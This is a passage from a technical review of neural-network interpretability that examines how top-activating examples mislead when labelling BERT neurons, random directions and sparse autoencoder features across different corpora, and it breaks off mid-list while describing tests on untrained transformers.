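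In the example, songs are a dataset-level concept because they replace recipes as the first coordinate grows, but only in corpus A. If A also contained song questions at (1.0, 8.0) and (0.8, 8.1), songs would occur at both ends of the range and no longer become more common along the direction, so they would be a local concept. The list of top examples would be the same. A reader can't tell from one corpus's list which of the three kinds of concept it shows, although only a global concept would justify naming the neuron after it.

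The top ten sentences for a neuron may be misleading even if it encodes a global concept. Sentences usually involve several concepts, so the top ten may share a concept other than the one the neuron encodes. Bolukbasi and colleagues also imagine a direction that combines ten global concepts, in a corpus where each sentence expresses exactly one concept. The top ten might then contain one sentence for each concept, and a reader would see no pattern.

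### Do the corpora occupy separate regions?

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose that the illusion comes from the peculiarities of each corpus, the similarity of neighbouring sentences, and the annotators' readiness to see patterns. To examine the first, they mapped the sentence embeddings in two dimensions and found that they clustered neatly by corpus. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings also identified the corpus with high accuracy. Aharoni and Goldberg had reported in 2020 that BERT's representations can separate texts by source.

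This supports the first half of the explanation, but only in general terms. A linear classifier can use whatever combination of the 768 coordinates best separates the corpora, so its success is weak evidence of where they lie along neuron 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured this more directly. For every neuron and every pair of corpora, they took the range from the tenth-highest to the highest activation in each corpus and checked whether the two ranges overlapped. The ranges overlapped in 38% of cases.

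In the remaining 62%, each of the ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than all ten from the other. The difference may often be small, but if a researcher merged two such corpora, the top ten sentences would all come from one of them. In the example, a joint list for the direction (−0.6, 0.8) would likewise contain recipes and nothing from the novels. A larger and more varied corpus therefore doesn't remove the illusion by itself. It may produce one consistent list and hide contrary evidence that separate lists would have revealed.

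### Do neighbouring sentences explain the patterns?

Separate regions explain why the lists differ, but not why each list has a pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to *local semantic coherence*, meaning that BERT places sentences with similar content near each other. They test whether a list of top examples resembles a set of neighbouring sentences.

For each top example, Bolukbasi and colleagues found the ten sentences in the corpus whose embeddings have the highest dot products with its own. They then compared three sets of dot products: between the top examples and these neighbours, among the top examples themselves, and between the top examples and random sentences. If the top examples all come from one cluster, the dot products among them should be about as high as those with their neighbours. If they share only a high activation, the dot products among them should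 be similar to those with random sentences. The paper shows one Quora neuron of each type. The annotators had called the clustered one meaningful and the other meaningless.

To compare all the directions, they defined a locality score. It measures how far two histograms overlap, here the histogram of dot products with neighbours and the histogram of dot products among top examples:

L(h₁, h₂) = Σ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σ max(h₁(i), h₂(i))

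The sums run over the bars of the histograms. With three bars of heights 3, 1 and 0 in one histogram and 1, 1 and 2 in the other, the score is (1 + 1 + 0) / (3 + 1 + 2), or 0.33. Identical histograms score 1 and histograms with no overlap score 0. The average score was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without, a difference very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004). Directions with a pattern also scored higher on average in each corpus separately, but the difference is clear only on Quora and in the novels, since p is 0.09 for QNLI and 0.06 for the Wikipedia sample.

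The result is too weak to support Bolukbasi and colleagues' conclusion that the patterns arise primarily from local geometry. Both averages are close to zero, so even in meaningful lists the top examples are mostly less alike than true neighbours. Some connection between patterns and locality was also to be expected, because a list has a pattern if its sentences resemble each other. If BERT places similar sentences near each other, such a list will score higher whatever the reason for the resemblance.

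Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that a global concept could produce the same score. They argue that it can't be the source when a direction's meaning changes from one corpus to the next. This is a fair argument against a single global concept, but it doesn't distinguish local concepts from dataset-level ones, since both can change with the corpus.

The test also uses dot products between CLS vectors to measure similarity, a purpose for which other researchers have found these vectors poor. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reports that, without further training, BERT's CLS vectors predict how close two sentences are in meaning less well than averages of GloVe vectors, an older type that gives each word the same vector in every context. The CLS vectors did better than GloVe as input for a trained classifier, averaging 84.7 over seven tasks compared with 81.5. They therefore contain information about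 meaning, but the distances between them don't reflect it well. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that averaging the vectors of all tokens consistently works better than using CLS. Bolukbasi and colleagues defend their choice on the grounds that CLS was the default in a popular software library and that their map of the embeddings showed coherent clusters. The clusters suggest that neighbours have something in common, though this may be wording or format as much as meaning.

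### Outliers and overactive readers

A few unusual sentences might also produce the whole effect. A point far from all others tends to have extreme values along many directions, so the same outliers could appear in many lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked this for the Quora questions. The 768 neurons each have a list of ten questions, which makes 7,680 places in total. One question about a word in a Dr. Dre song appears in 56 lists, one asking for songs similar to a Noel Gallagher song in 40, and one about the TV series "Skins" in 32. These three questions also have the highest average distance to the rest of the corpus. The most distant 1% of questions fill 48% of all places.

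The effect is strong but not universal, since the 7,680 places contain 4,551 different questions, most of which appear only once or twice. Bolukbasi and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the most distant 1% of questions, and then without the most distant 10%. They report that the illusion persisted both times but give no figures. Outliers therefore can't be the only cause, but they may explain particular lists. Several neurons respond most strongly to questions with nested quotation marks, and all three song questions that the paper prints for neuron 221 contain a quoted title. The neuron's apparent response to songs may arise partly because this punctuation makes a question unusual in many directions at once.

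The annotation results suggest that readers saw some patterns that weren't there. The six annotators reported an average of 0.56, 0.58, 0.82, 0.90, 0.92 and 1.6 patterns per direction. They didn't all read the same sets, which may account for some of the variation, but a nearly threefold difference is hard to explain that way.

Random sets are a better measure of over-reading because they weren't selected by a neuron's activations. Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and exactly one did in another 11, so at least one person saw a pattern in slightly more than half of the sets. The 14% figure applies only when two people must agree that there is some pattern. Individual annotators reported one about 33% of the time, and someone who reads lists alone should expect a similar rate, even when, as here, the reader doesn't know which sets are random.

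Over-reading can't explain the main result, though, because the same annotators found patterns in top examples far more often. By the same calculation, a single annotator reported a pattern in 84% of the neuron lists and 91% of the random-direction lists.

### Evidence that some directions are global

BERT could still have global directions despite the failure of the lists. To look for them, Bolukbasi and colleagues used whole corpora instead of the top ten sentences. They sorted the sentences of a corpus by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often a given token occurred in each. They did this for the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus. If a token's count consistently rises or consistently falls from one group to the next, its frequency changes monotonically with the neuron's activation. On Quora, for instance, "quick" becomes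 steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increases.

Five different counts can come in 5! = 120 orders. One rises throughout and one falls throughout, so the chance level for one corpus is 2/120, or 1.7%. The measured rates ranged from 22.7% to 29.6% of all neuron-token pairs, depending on the corpus.

Across all four corpora the rate was 1.9%, far above chance, since the 1.7% chance rate applies only to a single corpus. The probability that a token rises in all four corpora or falls in all four by chance is 2 × (1/120)⁴, about one in 100 million. A stricter comparison allows for the high rates within each corpus. If the results in the four corpora were independent, a token would rise in all four or fall in all four for about 0.06% of pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues observed 1.6% (0.8% rising and 0.8% falling), about 25 times as many.

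BERT seems to have directions that keep some of their meaning from one corpus to the next, but they account for only a small part of the patterns in a single corpus. On average, about 27% of pairs are monotonic in one corpus, but only 1.6%, about a seventeenth as many, go the same way in all four. The true share may be higher, because a single irregular count in any of the four corpora disqualifies a pair.

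The quotation mark changes monotonically along 125 of the 768 neurons, "can" along 120 and "is" along 99. People don't usually have tokens like these in mind when they name a neuron. Of the 20 tokens that change monotonically along the most neurons, "god" is the only noun, partly because a token had to be common in all four corpora to be included, which favours function words. The neurons also aren't independent. A single direction for, say, quoted speech will normally have a component along many neurons, so the 125 neurons for the quotation mark may reflect one global direction that isn't aligned with any of them.

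### Are these coordinates natural units?

The 768 numbers in a CLS vector may not be worth interpreting separately. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when they would be. Suppose that only linear operations, such as additions and matrix multiplications, surround a vector in the network. Multiplying the vector by an invertible matrix M and undoing this afterwards with M⁻¹ would change the coordinates without changing the network's output, so nothing in the computation makes the original coordinates special. They do matter if a function such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. The paper calls such coordinates a privileged basis and uses the word "neuron" only for them.

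By their account, a transformer's feed-forward activations have a privileged basis, but the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, does not. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates of a layer's output, which belong with the residual stream, whereas Geva and colleagues studied keys, which are feed-forward neurons. Vijayakumar's survey blurs this difference by treating both studies as research on feed-forward neurons. If the output coordinates are arbitrary, it is no surprise that they did no better than random directions, and the result may not apply to feed-forward neurons.

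In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) show that residual-stream coordinates are not entirely arbitrary. They recorded the activations of 12 language models from six families, not including BERT, on 627 sentences, averaging over the tokens of each sentence. For each coordinate of one model, they used some of the sentences to find the most correlated coordinate in another model, then measured the pair's correlation on the remaining sentences. They repeated this after a random rotation, which changes every coordinate but preserves all distances between sentences. If the coordinates were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference to these correlations.

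Randomly rotating the coordinates lowered the average correlation between models only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it did so in all 12 pairs of models. Correlations with human brain activity and with linguistic features such as grammatical correctness also fell. A rotation that de Varda and colleagues optimised to increase these correlations did much better than the original coordinates for other models and linguistic features, and somewhat better for the brain data. They therefore call the coordinates partially canonical, meaning that each carries more information than a random direction but far less than the best possible direction. Most of the coordinates' advantage over random directions develops during training.

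An advantage of this size is compatible with the results of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had only enough data to detect a very large difference (25 lists for neurons and 33 for random directions). A slight preference for some kind of information also doesn't give a coordinate a single meaning. De Varda and colleagues point out that a unit may be privileged in their sense and still be polysemantic.

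### Could the neurons simply be polysemantic?

According to *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), the BERT study implies that none of the concepts from the separate datasets reflects what the neurons encode. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) instead attributes the conflicting lists to "subtle polysemanticity", in which case each list may be correct but incomplete.

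The same data could come from a polysemantic neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for labelling such neurons, treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of groups, each activating it because of a different concept. If one group is common on Quora, another on Wikipedia and another in novels, each corpus will produce a list with a different, consistent pattern.

The explanation also covers random directions. Suppose that an embedding is a sum of concept directions d_i, each multiplied by the strength f_i of that concept in the sentence. The activation along any direction v is then

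⟨x, v⟩ = Σ f_i ⟨d_i, v⟩

and a randomly chosen v will have a dot product above zero with many of the d_i. Let these be 0.5 for questions about songs, 0.4 for dated events and 0.3 for emptying pockets, and let each concept have strength 10 wherever it occurs. On Quora the top examples are about songs, with an activation of 5. A corpus without such questions gives dated events at 4, and one with neither gives pockets at 3. The ranges don't overlap, as in 62% of the comparisons in BERT, and a search of all three corpora together would find only songs.

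Both accounts contradict the claim that neuron 221 responds only to songs, but they differ on whether it responds to songs at all, rather than to a certain type of Quora question. If the neuron is polysemantic and one of its concepts is songs, then a sentence about a song's meaning should also activate it in a novel or an encyclopedia. If songs are a dataset-level or local concept, the sentence may have no effect there. One could test this by rewriting the same content in the style of each corpus and measuring the activation. The question remains open because Bolukbasi and colleagues did not run this test, and their token counts concern common words.

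### Neurons that predict a particular word

Some feed-forward neurons may be less prone to the illusion because researchers can identify them without any list. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied next-token neurons, whose outgoing weights closely match the embedding of one token. For each neuron i, with outgoing weights w_i, they computed

s_i = max over tokens t of ⟨w_i, e_t⟩

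where e_t is the embedding of token t. A high score means that the neuron's activation promotes one particular token. They took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, and found the 20 prompts that activated each most strongly among 10,000 from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic papers.

They argue that such neurons may escape the illusion for two reasons. A neuron tied to one token is more likely to behave consistently across contexts than the neurons in the BERT study. The top prompts also come from a mixture of sources, so a pattern they share is stronger evidence of what the neuron does. Of the 50 sets of prompts they checked, all drew on at least two parts of the Pile, and 36 drew on four or more.

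The argument from the weights is better because weights don't depend on a corpus. But it concerns the token a neuron promotes, not the inputs that activate it, and Neo and colleagues found that these inputs can be quite varied. For example, one neuron promotes the token "number". Attention heads, which carry information between tokens, activate it in different contexts: one head does so in phrases like "peaked at number one", and another in phrases like "passport number". A corpus of music news would probably yield a list of examples about chart positions, and a corpus of official forms a list about identification, though the neuron promotes the same token in both.

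The mixture of sources offers less protection against the illusion. Neo and colleagues did not compare separate lists of top prompts for each part of the Pile, and they note that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of context, such as ordinary prose. All the top prompts might then come from a single part of the Pile. Neo and colleagues also looked only at the strongest activations and leave the rest of the range to future work.

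## Corpus dependence in sparse autoencoder features

Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to obtain units with one meaning each, so SAE features should be less prone to the illusion found in BERT. If a feature responds only to songs, its top examples should be songs in every corpus where it activates. But a top-ten list has ten entries even if the feature activates only weakly in that corpus. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations include similar bridges and other tourist attractions. In a corpus that never mentions the Golden Gate, the top examples could therefore suggest that the feature represents bridges in general, even though it has a clear, more specific meaning.

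### The same features on four corpora

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues examined how much a feature's apparent interpretability depends on the corpus. They used two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger, multilingual Apertus-8B, each with an SAE trained on the Pile. They took 10,000 texts of 32 tokens from each of four corpora: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia and source code from GitHub. For each corpus, a language model read up to ten of the texts that most activated a feature and wrote a label for that feature.

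A language model then helped to score each label in four ways. *Simulation* is the correlation between the real activations and those the model predicts from the label. *Detection* measures how well the model can tell activating texts from others, and *fuzzing* measures how well it can tell whether the tokens marked in a text are the activating ones. *Purity* measures how far the strongest activations are confined to texts that fit the label.

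The choice of corpus mattered even before scoring. On Pythia, 258 of the sampled features had an activating text in at least one corpus, but only 190 had one in all four. About a quarter of these features therefore had no activating texts in at least one corpus.

To find out whether a feature keeps its score, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

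ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose four features score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on one corpus. If they score the same on a second corpus, the ICC is 1. If they instead score 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is still 0.5, but the ICC falls to 0, because a feature's score on one corpus no longer helps predict its score on the other. By a common convention, values below 0.5 count as poor.

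The table gives the ICC when the corpus changes, when the random draw of examples changes, and when only the wording of the label changes. To vary the draw, van der Ben and colleagues used one corpus and picked ten texts at random from each feature's top 100, repeating this five times.

| What changes | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia-160M | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
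| Corpus | Apertus-8B | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Wording | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Wording | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

For simulation scores on Pythia, the ICC across corpora is 0.028, so a feature's score on one corpus barely predicts its score on another. This instability probably comes mostly from changing the texts rather than from unreliable scoring by the language model. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded the labels and scored them on the same texts, simulation and detection scores hardly changed.

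A researcher who compared only average scores would miss this and conclude that the choice of corpus matters little. For Pythia, the mean simulation score was 0.71 on the Pile, 0.67 on C4, 0.66 on Wikipedia and 0.57 on code, and the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69.

The averages were much less stable across draws. For simulation on Pythia, they were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, although with 239 features, chance should move such an average by only about 0.02. The same draws were high and low on Apertus, where the averages were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Something common to all features must have differed from draw to draw, possibly the texts used for scoring, which van der Ben and colleagues suspect caused the noise.

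The shift also lowers the ICC for draws, because the version of the ICC the paper uses for them counts the shift as inconsistency within each feature. The shift can even push the ICC below zero, so negative values don't mean that features are less consistent than chance, although the paper suggests they do. Based on a rough estimate from the published averages and spreads, removing the shift would raise the simulation ICC on Pythia to about 0.1, which is still poor.

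### Do the best features stay the best?

Researchers often use scores to choose a few features for closer study. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore took the ten highest-scoring features on each corpus and measured how much these sets overlapped. For simulation scores, the ratio of observed overlap to that expected by chance was 0.68 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. For the top 20 features, the ratios were 1.21 and 1.23, respectively.

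The paper's text gives 0.68 as the result for the Pile against C4 on both models, but its full table lists 0.68 as the average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia. The table must be right, because a single pair could not score 0.68. With ten features chosen from about 190, a pair scores 0 if it shares no feature and about 2 if it shares one. The averages correspond to two or three shared features in total across all six pairs, and chance would give about three. So the top ten for simulation does not carry over reliably between corpora, but the result for the Pile and C4 in particular remains unclear.

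Van der Ben and colleagues argue that domain differences can't explain instability between the Pile and C4, since both contain general web text. This argument is only partly convincing, because the Pile also includes code, books and academic papers. A feature for citations might have excellent examples in the Pile and hardly any in C4.

The results for detection are more favourable. The overlap between its top tens was 4.3 times chance on Pythia and 9.2 times on Apertus. Its low ICC on Pythia may also partly reflect how little the features differ. On the Pile, scores averaged 0.655 (guessing gives 0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.086. When scores are this close together, small errors can change their order.

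### What happens to the labels

These results all measure how well labels predict activations, which isn't the same as what the features respond to. A feature that is easy to describe on medical text and hard to describe on code may simply be specific to medicine. Van der Ben and colleagues make this point, and they don't treat every change between corpora as an error. The short texts may also affect the results, because 32 tokens are usually too few to reveal that a feature depends on something a paragraph earlier.

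The labels themselves are more relevant to the BERT study's question. The paper lists the labels of four features on every corpus, shortened here, with their simulation scores.

| Feature | Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7223 | Bacterial species and infection (0.87) | Diseases, viruses, bacteria (0.88) | Diseases and medical conditions (0.69) | Computer viruses (0.79) |
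| Pythia 3070 | Products, services, technical processes (0.81) | Promotional text (0.74) | Disclosures or directives (0.44) | Assembly language comments (0.74) |
| Apertus 63699 | Headings and titles (0.68) | Physical properties of objects (0.77) | Attribution of statements (0.82) | Assembly language (0.82) |
| Apertus 4081 | Titles and headings (0.68) | The end of a phrase (0.81) | Passive constructions with "by" (0.64) | Assembly language comments (0.48) |

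Feature 7223 shows the harmless kind of corpus dependence. Each corpus's list of maximally activating examples is incomplete, but together the lists suggest a broader idea of infection that covers both bacteria and computer viruses. A reader with only the Wikipedia list would have named the feature too narrowly.

Feature 63699 is much more like neuron 221 in BERT. The feature's four labels have nothing obvious in common, yet each predicts its activations fairly well on the label's own corpus, so a good score on one corpus doesn't rule out the illusion. The feature may have several meanings, or one that none of the labels captures.

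Some labels probably reflect the corpus more than the feature. Three of the four features received a label about assembly language on GitHub code, although they come from two different models. In the BERT study, a few unusual questions made up a large share of the top examples across many neurons, and assembly code may have the same effect here. Both Apertus features seem to respond to titles and headings on the Pile. If cutting each text to 32 tokens left only the opening of a document, many of the texts would contain a title. Van der Ben and colleagues chose these features as illustrations, so they don't show how common such cases are.

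To compare the labels of all the features, van der Ben and colleagues turned each label into a vector and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The labels a feature received on different corpora had an average similarity of 0.84 on Pythia and 0.82 on Apertus. These averages are only slightly above the 0.81 for the labels of feature 4081, which share no obvious concept according to the paper. Rewordings of the same label score about 0.95. The measure evidently gives high values to almost any two short descriptions of text. The averages would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between labels of different features, which the paper doesn't report.

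### A feature that survives translation

Templeton and colleagues tested a clear feature label on inputs unlike those that had suggested it. They ran Claude 3 Sonnet on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek. They removed any English in parentheses so that the feature could not respond to the English name. The Golden Gate feature fired strongly on every sentence they printed and had the highest average activation of any feature on each one.

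This is stronger evidence than another list of top examples. Templeton and colleagues did not choose the sentences for how strongly they activated the feature, so the feature could have failed to respond. The sentences also keep the subject while changing nearly all the tokens, so a shared word or spelling can't explain the result. The BERT study did not include such a test.

The feature also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Claude 3 Sonnet can process images, and the SAE takes its input from a middle layer of the model, where the activations for text and images evidently have something in common. This result extends the label to a kind of input that no text corpus contains. It is a weaker test of sensitivity, because Templeton and colleagues show examples of images that activate the feature but do not report how many bridge pictures do.

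Neither check shows that most SAE features carry over this well. Templeton and colleagues chose the Golden Gate feature and three others for their straightforward interpretations, and they say the four aren't representative. They call the translated sentences a basic check and leave systematic measurement of sensitivity to later work. A famous landmark is also an easy case, since every language has a name for it.

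Their features for programming syntax carried over less well. Features chosen for their response to Python also responded to some extent to the related language Java, but not to more distant languages such as Haskell. Someone who saw only Python examples might label such a feature "function arguments", which would be too broad. Templeton and colleagues expected more abstract features to span many languages, but had so far found only one concrete example, a feature for errors in code.

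### The corpus behind the SAE

An SAE feature also depends on a second corpus, the one that supplied the activations for training the SAE. This corpus influences which features exist. Searching for top examples won't reveal a concept that has no feature.

Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but their largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. A concept's frequency in the training text best predicted whether it had its own feature. The chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1/n, where n is the number of the SAE's features that are ever active. The largest SAE had about 12 million such features, so the threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. Several broader features can together represent a concept that lacks its own.

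The SAE's training text closely resembled the text on which Anthropic had trained the model, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept needs to be frequent in the model's training data or in the SAE's. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Connor Kissane and others changed only the SAE's data. They trained one SAE on the Pile and another on chat data, both with activations from the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier work by Andy Arditi and others had identified a "refusal direction" that governs whether a model refuses a request. Kissane and colleagues tried to write Qwen's refusal direction as a sum of a few SAE features.

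The SAE trained on the Pile did not give a sparse, interpretable reconstruction of the refusal direction. Its most relevant feature was coarse and worked less well for steering the model than the direction itself. The SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the direction better and had more useful features for steering. Kissane and colleagues describe these results, which cover one small model and one direction, as preliminary. The results still show that a concept can be important to a model's behavior but hard to find in an SAE trained on the wrong kind of text.

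One reason is that an SAE can't separate concepts that its training data never separates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the problem for two features that always occur together. Suppose that every refusal in the training text comes with an apology of the same strength f, and that the model represents the two by perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1. The activation is then

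x = f d₁ + f d₂ = f (d₁ + d₂)

An SAE can reconstruct x with two features or with a single feature in the direction d₁ + d₂. The penalty that Templeton and colleagues use multiplies each activation by the length of its direction. The total penalty is f + f = 2f for two features and √2 f, or about 1.4f, for the single feature, so training favours the combined feature. On a corpus of business letters with apologies but no refusals, this feature may still activate at about half strength, and its top examples will all be apologies. The feature would then appear to have one meaning on letters and another on chat logs.

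Later work complicates the idea that only chat data can produce features for refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines an instruction-tuned model using an SAE trained on the base model's activations on general text. The paper finds that one of the SAE's 32,768 features promotes "as" and its Chinese equivalents, words the model tends to use to open a refusal. "As" is common in general text, so such a feature is unsurprising and needn't represent refusal as a concept.

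The same search found no comparable feature for confabulation, in which a model makes up an answer. The strongest candidates responded to topics, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. An SAE trained on different data might have learned such a feature, so the model may still represent confabulation.

Many SAEs are now trained on mixed data. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used about two billion tokens, with 86% of the examples from web text and about 10% from two collections of chat logs. Its SAEs had features that made models refuse more unsafe requests, although in Llama 3.1 8B they also increased refusals of safe requests and lowered performance on other tasks. A small share of chat data may be enough to produce such features, but it is hard to say what the chat logs contributed without a matching SAE trained only on web text.

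A training corpus can also be too narrow. In the comments on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a reader asked what would happen if an SAE were trained only on refusals. The reply, offered as a guess, was that the SAE would use its spare capacity for niche combinations of concepts. Templeton and colleagues observed something similar when they enlarged an SAE without narrowing its data. A single San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE corresponded to eleven more specific features in their largest.

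*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs recover the same features more reliably when they train on more activations, and that good performance on other measures doesn't guarantee this consistency. SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different features if they start from different random values. A comparison of SAEs trained on two corpora therefore needs a second SAE from each corpus, to show how much SAEs differ when the corpus is the same.

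### Choosing a corpus

The corpus should match the claim made about the feature. Someone who wants to know what a feature does in a chatbot should search conversations, preferably using the chat model's own activations. Top examples from Wikipedia can support a claim about encyclopedic text. A feature that responds to a concept only in that kind of text may still be useful for studying it, as long as the label states the restriction.

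To support a claim about more than one corpus, researchers should search several and keep the lists separate, since one corpus can fill a merged list. They should print the activations next to the examples. If a feature reaches 9 on medical papers and 0.5 on source code, its top examples from code are weak evidence of its main meaning. Researchers should also report empty lists, since leaving out features that are inactive on one corpus would make features look more consistent across corpora than they are overall.

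Finding examples of rare concepts requires a large corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues used samples of 320,000 tokens each. The rarest concepts for which the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues tended to have a feature occur about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that rare has less than a 3% chance of appearing in a 320,000-token sample. A corpus would need 120 million tokens to contain ten mentions of it on average.

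Researchers also need the baseline that the BERT study lacked, which compares one list from each half of a corpus to show how much lists differ when the corpus stays the same. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeated draws for a similar reason. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, its size, how they selected examples and at least one measure of stability.

The researcher should not use the last corpus to write the label. They might write the label from web pages and books, settle the wording, and then test it on conversations or on text in another language. The test should include texts that fit the label whether or not they activate the feature, like the translated sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge. If the feature doesn't activate on them, the researcher can narrow the label to the domains where it held and test the narrower label on new text.

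## Coherent patterns in random directions and untrained networks

Researchers use a null control to judge how much evidence a coherent list of examples provides for a label. They make the same kind of list for something with no learned meaning of its own, such as a random direction or a network with random weights, and count how often those lists also look coherent. Testing the label on new text is a separate check that shows only where the label holds.

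Bayes' rule shows how much that rate matters. Let M be the hypothesis that a unit has a learned meaning that matches the pattern in its list, and C the observation that the list is coherent. Then

P(M | C) / P(not M | C) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(C | M) / P(C | not M)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Nobody can observe P(C | not M) directly, so we use the share of coherent lists under the control as a proxy. The rates below are invented, and we assume the reader starts out 50% confident in M.

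| Coherent lists if M is true | Coherent lists under the control | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a coherent list | Confidence after an incoherent list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% | 31% |

With a control rate of 80%, a coherent list raises the reader's confidence by only three percentage points, while an incoherent one lowers it by 17. The last row could describe a reader with a stricter standard for what counts as a pattern, who misses more of the real meanings but learns much more from each coherent list. In BERT, neurons and random directions produced patterns about equally often, so the ratio of the two rates was close to 1.

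### Random directions in image networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared single units with random directions before BERT existed, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked at the images that most activated each, and questioned the practice of inferring a unit's meaning from such images.

Szegedy and colleagues did this for a convolutional network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and for AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet photographs. In both cases they searched images the network had not seen in training. One MNIST unit had only 0s, 5s and 6s among its top images, and they described it as sensitive to a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for one random direction were 2s, which they described as sensitivity to a loop at the lower left. They found the top images for random directions as meaningful as those for units in both networks, and suggested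 that the space of activations as a whole carries the meaning, rather than the individual units.

The evidence is thin by later standards. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows themselves, by eye, and printed four rows of each kind for MNIST. They reported no score and no count of directions that failed to produce a pattern. MNIST also makes coherent patterns easier to find, because a network trained to tell ten digits apart tends to place images of the same digit close together in its upper layers. One or two digits can therefore dominate the top images for many directions. A row of 2s described as "loop at the lower left" could be described equally well as "the digit 2".

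### What happened when researchers rotated the units

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the same idea with a measurement instead of a visual impression. They used a dataset called Broden, in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit they took the strongest 0.5% of its activations over all positions in all images and compared that area M with the area L that people had marked for a concept. The score is the intersection over union:

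IoU = total area of (M ∩ L) / total area of (M ∪ L)

The unit counts as a detector of the concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since M and L need to share only about 8% of their area if they are equally large.

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Each new coordinate is a random combination of the old units. The rotation destroys no information, because undoing it restores the network's original outputs. Yet the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, when it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as interpretable as units. Partial rotations also lowered the number, and the drop grew with the size of the rotation.

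*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer paper on the method, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of concepts fell in both. The paper also retrained the upper layers of a scene network to check that a network can learn from rotated activations. Accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

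Both findings can be right because they concern different parts of a unit's activation range. The top images come from the extreme end, whereas the IoU covers every image and falls with each marked area the unit misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heads cover 20,000 patches in a dataset and that a direction is active on 20,000 patches, of which 1,000 show heads. The IoU is 1,000 / 39,000, or 0.026, so the direction isn't a head detector, but its ten strongest patches could still all show heads. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the top patches for a rotated direction look like a consistent set of heads, but its IoU is lower than that of the best single unit. For most of the five concepts they illustrate, however, even the top patches look better for the single unit, which Szegedy and colleagues' account doesn't predict.

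Part of the 80% may reflect gaps in Broden's vocabulary. A random combination of units might respond consistently to something Broden has no word for, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that such a unit would score badly. AlexNet's units also have a special status that BERT's output coordinates did not show, which is to be expected because AlexNet applies a ReLU to each unit separately. This makes the units a privileged basis in the sense that Elhage and colleagues describe.

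### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

A random direction in a trained network still depends on everything the network has learned. To remove the learning as well, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks with random weights. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

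- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise that has the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix;
- the same, except that the model keeps its trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input;
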